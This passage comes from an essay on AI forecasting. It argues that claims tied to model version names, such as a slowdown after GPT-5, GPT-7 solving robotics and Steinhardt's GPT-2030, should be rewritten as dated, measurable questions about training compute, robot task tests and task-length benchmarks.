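3. GPT-6 would need ten times as many again, and building a site with 2.5 gigawatts of power may take four years.
4. A tenfold increase in four years is only 1.8-fold a year, compared with perhaps tenfold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.
5. So progress will slow towards its historical rate, unless GPT-5 can do research and speeds up progress in other ways.

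"GPT-5" could mean the product that OpenAI sells under that name or a training run with ten times as many GPUs as GPT-4's. The forecast's arithmetic depends on the second meaning, because a power shortage starts when a run reaches a certain size, regardless of when a company announces a product.

The two readings of "after GPT-5" stopped referring to the same point when OpenAI released a GPT-5 with only about 2.5 times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-6 Astra followed just 13 months later, with somewhere between 4 and 50 times GPT-5's compute. If "after GPT-5" means after August 2025, a jump of that size counts against a slowdown. But it could also mean after a model as large as the GPT-5 that the argument assumed. If OpenAI used little more than the reported 100,000 GPUs, Astra was smaller than that, and OpenAI had not yet reached the point where the slowdown was supposed to begin. The author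 gave the possibility that GPT-5 would be smaller than assumed as one reason for low confidence in the forecast.

A rewritten question could use the number of GPUs or the power they draw, but outsiders have better estimates of training compute. The author assumed that hardware improves 1.3-fold a year. With 1.8-fold growth in GPUs, compute would grow 1.3 × 1.8 ≈ 2.3-fold a year. The largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. The two growth rates then lead to these predictions for the largest run:

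| Time after mid-2025 | If growth slows (2.3-fold a year) | If growth continues (fivefold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Three years | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. After two years, an error of that size could put a run on the wrong side of a threshold halfway between the predictions. After three years there is more room, so the better question is:

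> Will anyone train a model with more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before August 2028, according to Epoch AI's central estimate on 1 January 2029?

A No would support the author's claim of a slowdown and a Yes would count against it, whatever anyone calls the model. The question would still work if companies can spread one training run over several data centres, which was the strongest objection from readers. The author accepted in an update that this probably made the claim wrong, in which case the answer will be Yes.

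The exception for research needs its own threshold, and the post contains the numbers for one. Its author took software efficiency to improve 1.7-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 1.7 × 1.3 × 1.8 ≈ 4-fold a year after the slowdown. If GPT-5 made researchers productive enough to double the speed of software and hardware progress, both of those factors would be squared:

1.7² × 1.3² × 1.8 ≈ 8.8-fold a year.

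"Unlocks research ability" thus means doubling the speed of technical progress, which is much harder than completing some research tasks. A model could finish half of a laboratory's short tasks and barely change the overall pace if the hard part is deciding what to try.

Faster progress alone wouldn't show that AI had met this bar either, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Kanchwala reports that OpenAI attributes its faster pre-training progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently due to reasoning models. The author was right to expect much of the improvement to come from software, but underestimated how much could.

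### "GPT-7 could solve robotics"

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, made a similar claim at an industry fair in Shanghai in October 2026. He said that, after GPT-6, the turning point for robots could come within a year or two. He added that GPT-7, "due out next year", might completely solve the field's current bottlenecks, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'* has a more tentative translation, in which it is "possible that, say, a GPT-7 model released next year" could do so.

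The word "say" suggests that Wang meant GPT-7 as an example of a strong model in 2027, so any company's model could fulfill the forecast. He could also have been predicting what one OpenAI product would achieve. If OpenAI released GPT-7 in 2027 as an assistant for office work, and a Google model made household robots practical the same year, the forecast would be right on the first reading and wrong on the second. If OpenAI instead called its 2027 model GPT-6.5 and it worked well in robots, the forecast would still be right on the first reading, but the second couldn't be judged without a GPT-7.

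Wang has a measure of his own, which makes the claim unusually easy to rewrite. He would consider the turning point reached when robots can follow spoken or written instructions to complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings. A question based on it could be:

> Will an AI model released by the end of 2027 enable a robot to pass the following test by 30 June 2028? An independent group chooses 50 homes and workplaces that the robot has never seen, and 20 ordinary tasks in each. The robot receives only spoken or written instructions, with no remote operator and no retraining for the site. It must finish at least 16 tasks in at least 40 of the places, taking no more than three times as long as a person.

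The number of settings and the time limit are additions, but Wang named efficiency as a weakness of current robots. The second 80%, the share of settings, also matters. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, reported an August version of the threshold that included only the share of tasks. A robot that finished every task in 35 settings and 8 of 20 tasks in each of the other 15 would complete 82% overall and pass the August version but fail the October one. A robot that finished 16 of 20 tasks in each of 40 settings and none in the other 10 would pass the October version with only 64% overall.

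A stable threshold also lets people see when a forecaster has changed their mind. In August, Wang expected the turning point in two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. Less than two months later, after the launch of GPT-6, he said one or two years. His target was nearly the same both times, so he had become much more optimistic about the technology. If he had said only that "GPT-7 will solve robotics", an earlier date might just have meant that he expected OpenAI to release GPT-7 sooner.

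### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

Forecasters who want a short name for a future system can include a date in it. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) used "GPT2030" for a hypothetical system with the abilities, computing resources and speed he projected for language models in 2030. The label doesn't depend on what OpenAI sells that year. Others can use his figures, as in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a later post about how much work copies of such a system could do.

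Steinhardt had run the forecasting contest whose participants badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. He thought people too often start from today's best model and add whatever improvement feels reasonable. He wanted them to measure the past rate of progress, extend it, and then consider why it might speed up or slow down. This method requires dates and quantities, so it can't be used with version steps of unknown size.

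The year 2030 hasn't arrived, so a prediction that has yet to come true hasn't failed. Several already look too cautious:

| Steinhardt's prediction for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Reached, judging by the open problems that OpenAI's models have solved |
| Works for several human-equivalent days before it needs a reset or guidance | Reached on METR's tasks, where GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours; well short of it on OpenAI's own research tasks |
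| Runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, while people set the direction and judge the results | Partly reached: OpenAI's agents finish almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks |
| About 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute | Not known to have been reached, but fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would pass it in 2027 |
| 40% chance of being able to assemble a scale-model Ferrari without help | Open: in August, Wang said Unitree's robots needed retraining for every new task |

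Steinhardt relied partly on Metaculus, whose median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028, about three years too late. He was right to expect slower progress on physical tasks, where data is more expensive to collect.

A numerical forecast can still be uninformative. Steinhardt expected models to work at five times human thinking speed, with a middle range from half to 20 times. By his own measurements, GPT-4 already ran at about human speed in April 2023, so speeds could have stayed the same for seven years and still fallen within that range. His mathematics forecast is much more specific. He gave GPT2030 a 50% chance of beating the median member of a particular university's mathematics faculty on five theorems picked at random from a named journal, in both the share of problems solved and the time taken.

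A date label can also come to mean a level of ability. A commenter on *What will GPT-2030 look like?* argued that if GPT2030 would greatly accelerate AI research, a 2027 model would already accelerate it substantially, so systems with GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030. This makes sense only if "GPT2030" means a set of abilities, because the best model of 2030 can't arrive early. Writers can avoid the confusion by saying "the best public model on 1 January 2030" when they mean the date, and listing the abilities when they mean those.

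### When to keep the version name

People planning around a product launch should ask about the product by name. The question then needs only a date, a definition of "released" and perhaps a clause covering successor products.

Buyers also need model names, because they pay for a particular model at a particular price. In *GPT-6还没玩明白，OpenAI高管：八九成研究已押向GPT-7、GPT-8* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 advises buyers to count the cost of the whole job, including the time people spend explaining and checking the work. Suppose one model costs $1 per job and needs 15 minutes of checking, while another costs $3 and needs 10 minutes. If the checker earns $60 an hour, the second model is cheaper overall, at $13 per job compared with $16.

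The next version matters to buyers as well. In the same report, Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, says that 80% to 90% of the company's research is aimed at GPT-7, GPT-8 and later models, and that a new generation can remove problems people are now working hard to fix. A firm about to spend six months building a workaround for GPT-6 has good reason to ask when GPT-7 will arrive. But it can't tell from Power's percentages when that will be, or whether GPT-7 will fix its problem. To find out whether a release fixes the problem, the firm should write down the task that fails today and try it on each new release.

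A forecaster can also keep an existing model's name as a fixed comparison, as long as they specify the model version, the test and the settings.

### Plain language for public debate

Someone might object that all this is too technical for a newspaper or a parliament. "GPT-7 will be able to do research" is short and easy to remember, and few voters will read a paragraph about panels and cost limits. That is a fair complaint about resolution criteria, but a threshold doesn't have to be technical:

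| Technical version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| A 50% success rate on 40-hour research tasks before 1 January 2028 | By the end of 2027, AI will be able to do a week of an expert researcher's work and get it right at least half the time |
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | More than five times the computing that went into GPT-4 |
| At least 16 of 20 tasks in at least 40 of 50 unfamiliar settings | A robot that can do four out of five chores in four out of five homes it has never seen |

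Organisations that write for the public already describe progress in measurable terms. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares the original ChatGPT model, which could handle tasks of 36 seconds, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could handle tasks of about two hours. Readers can follow this without knowing about benchmarks, but they should also be told that the model succeeds at tasks of that length only about half the time.

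The plain versions leave out who runs the test, what it may cost and what happens if nobody runs it. News reports about inflation similarly give a percentage without listing the goods in the price index, and anyone who doubts the figure can look up the method. A politician who warns about AI could likewise give the plain version in a speech and publish the full question alongside it.
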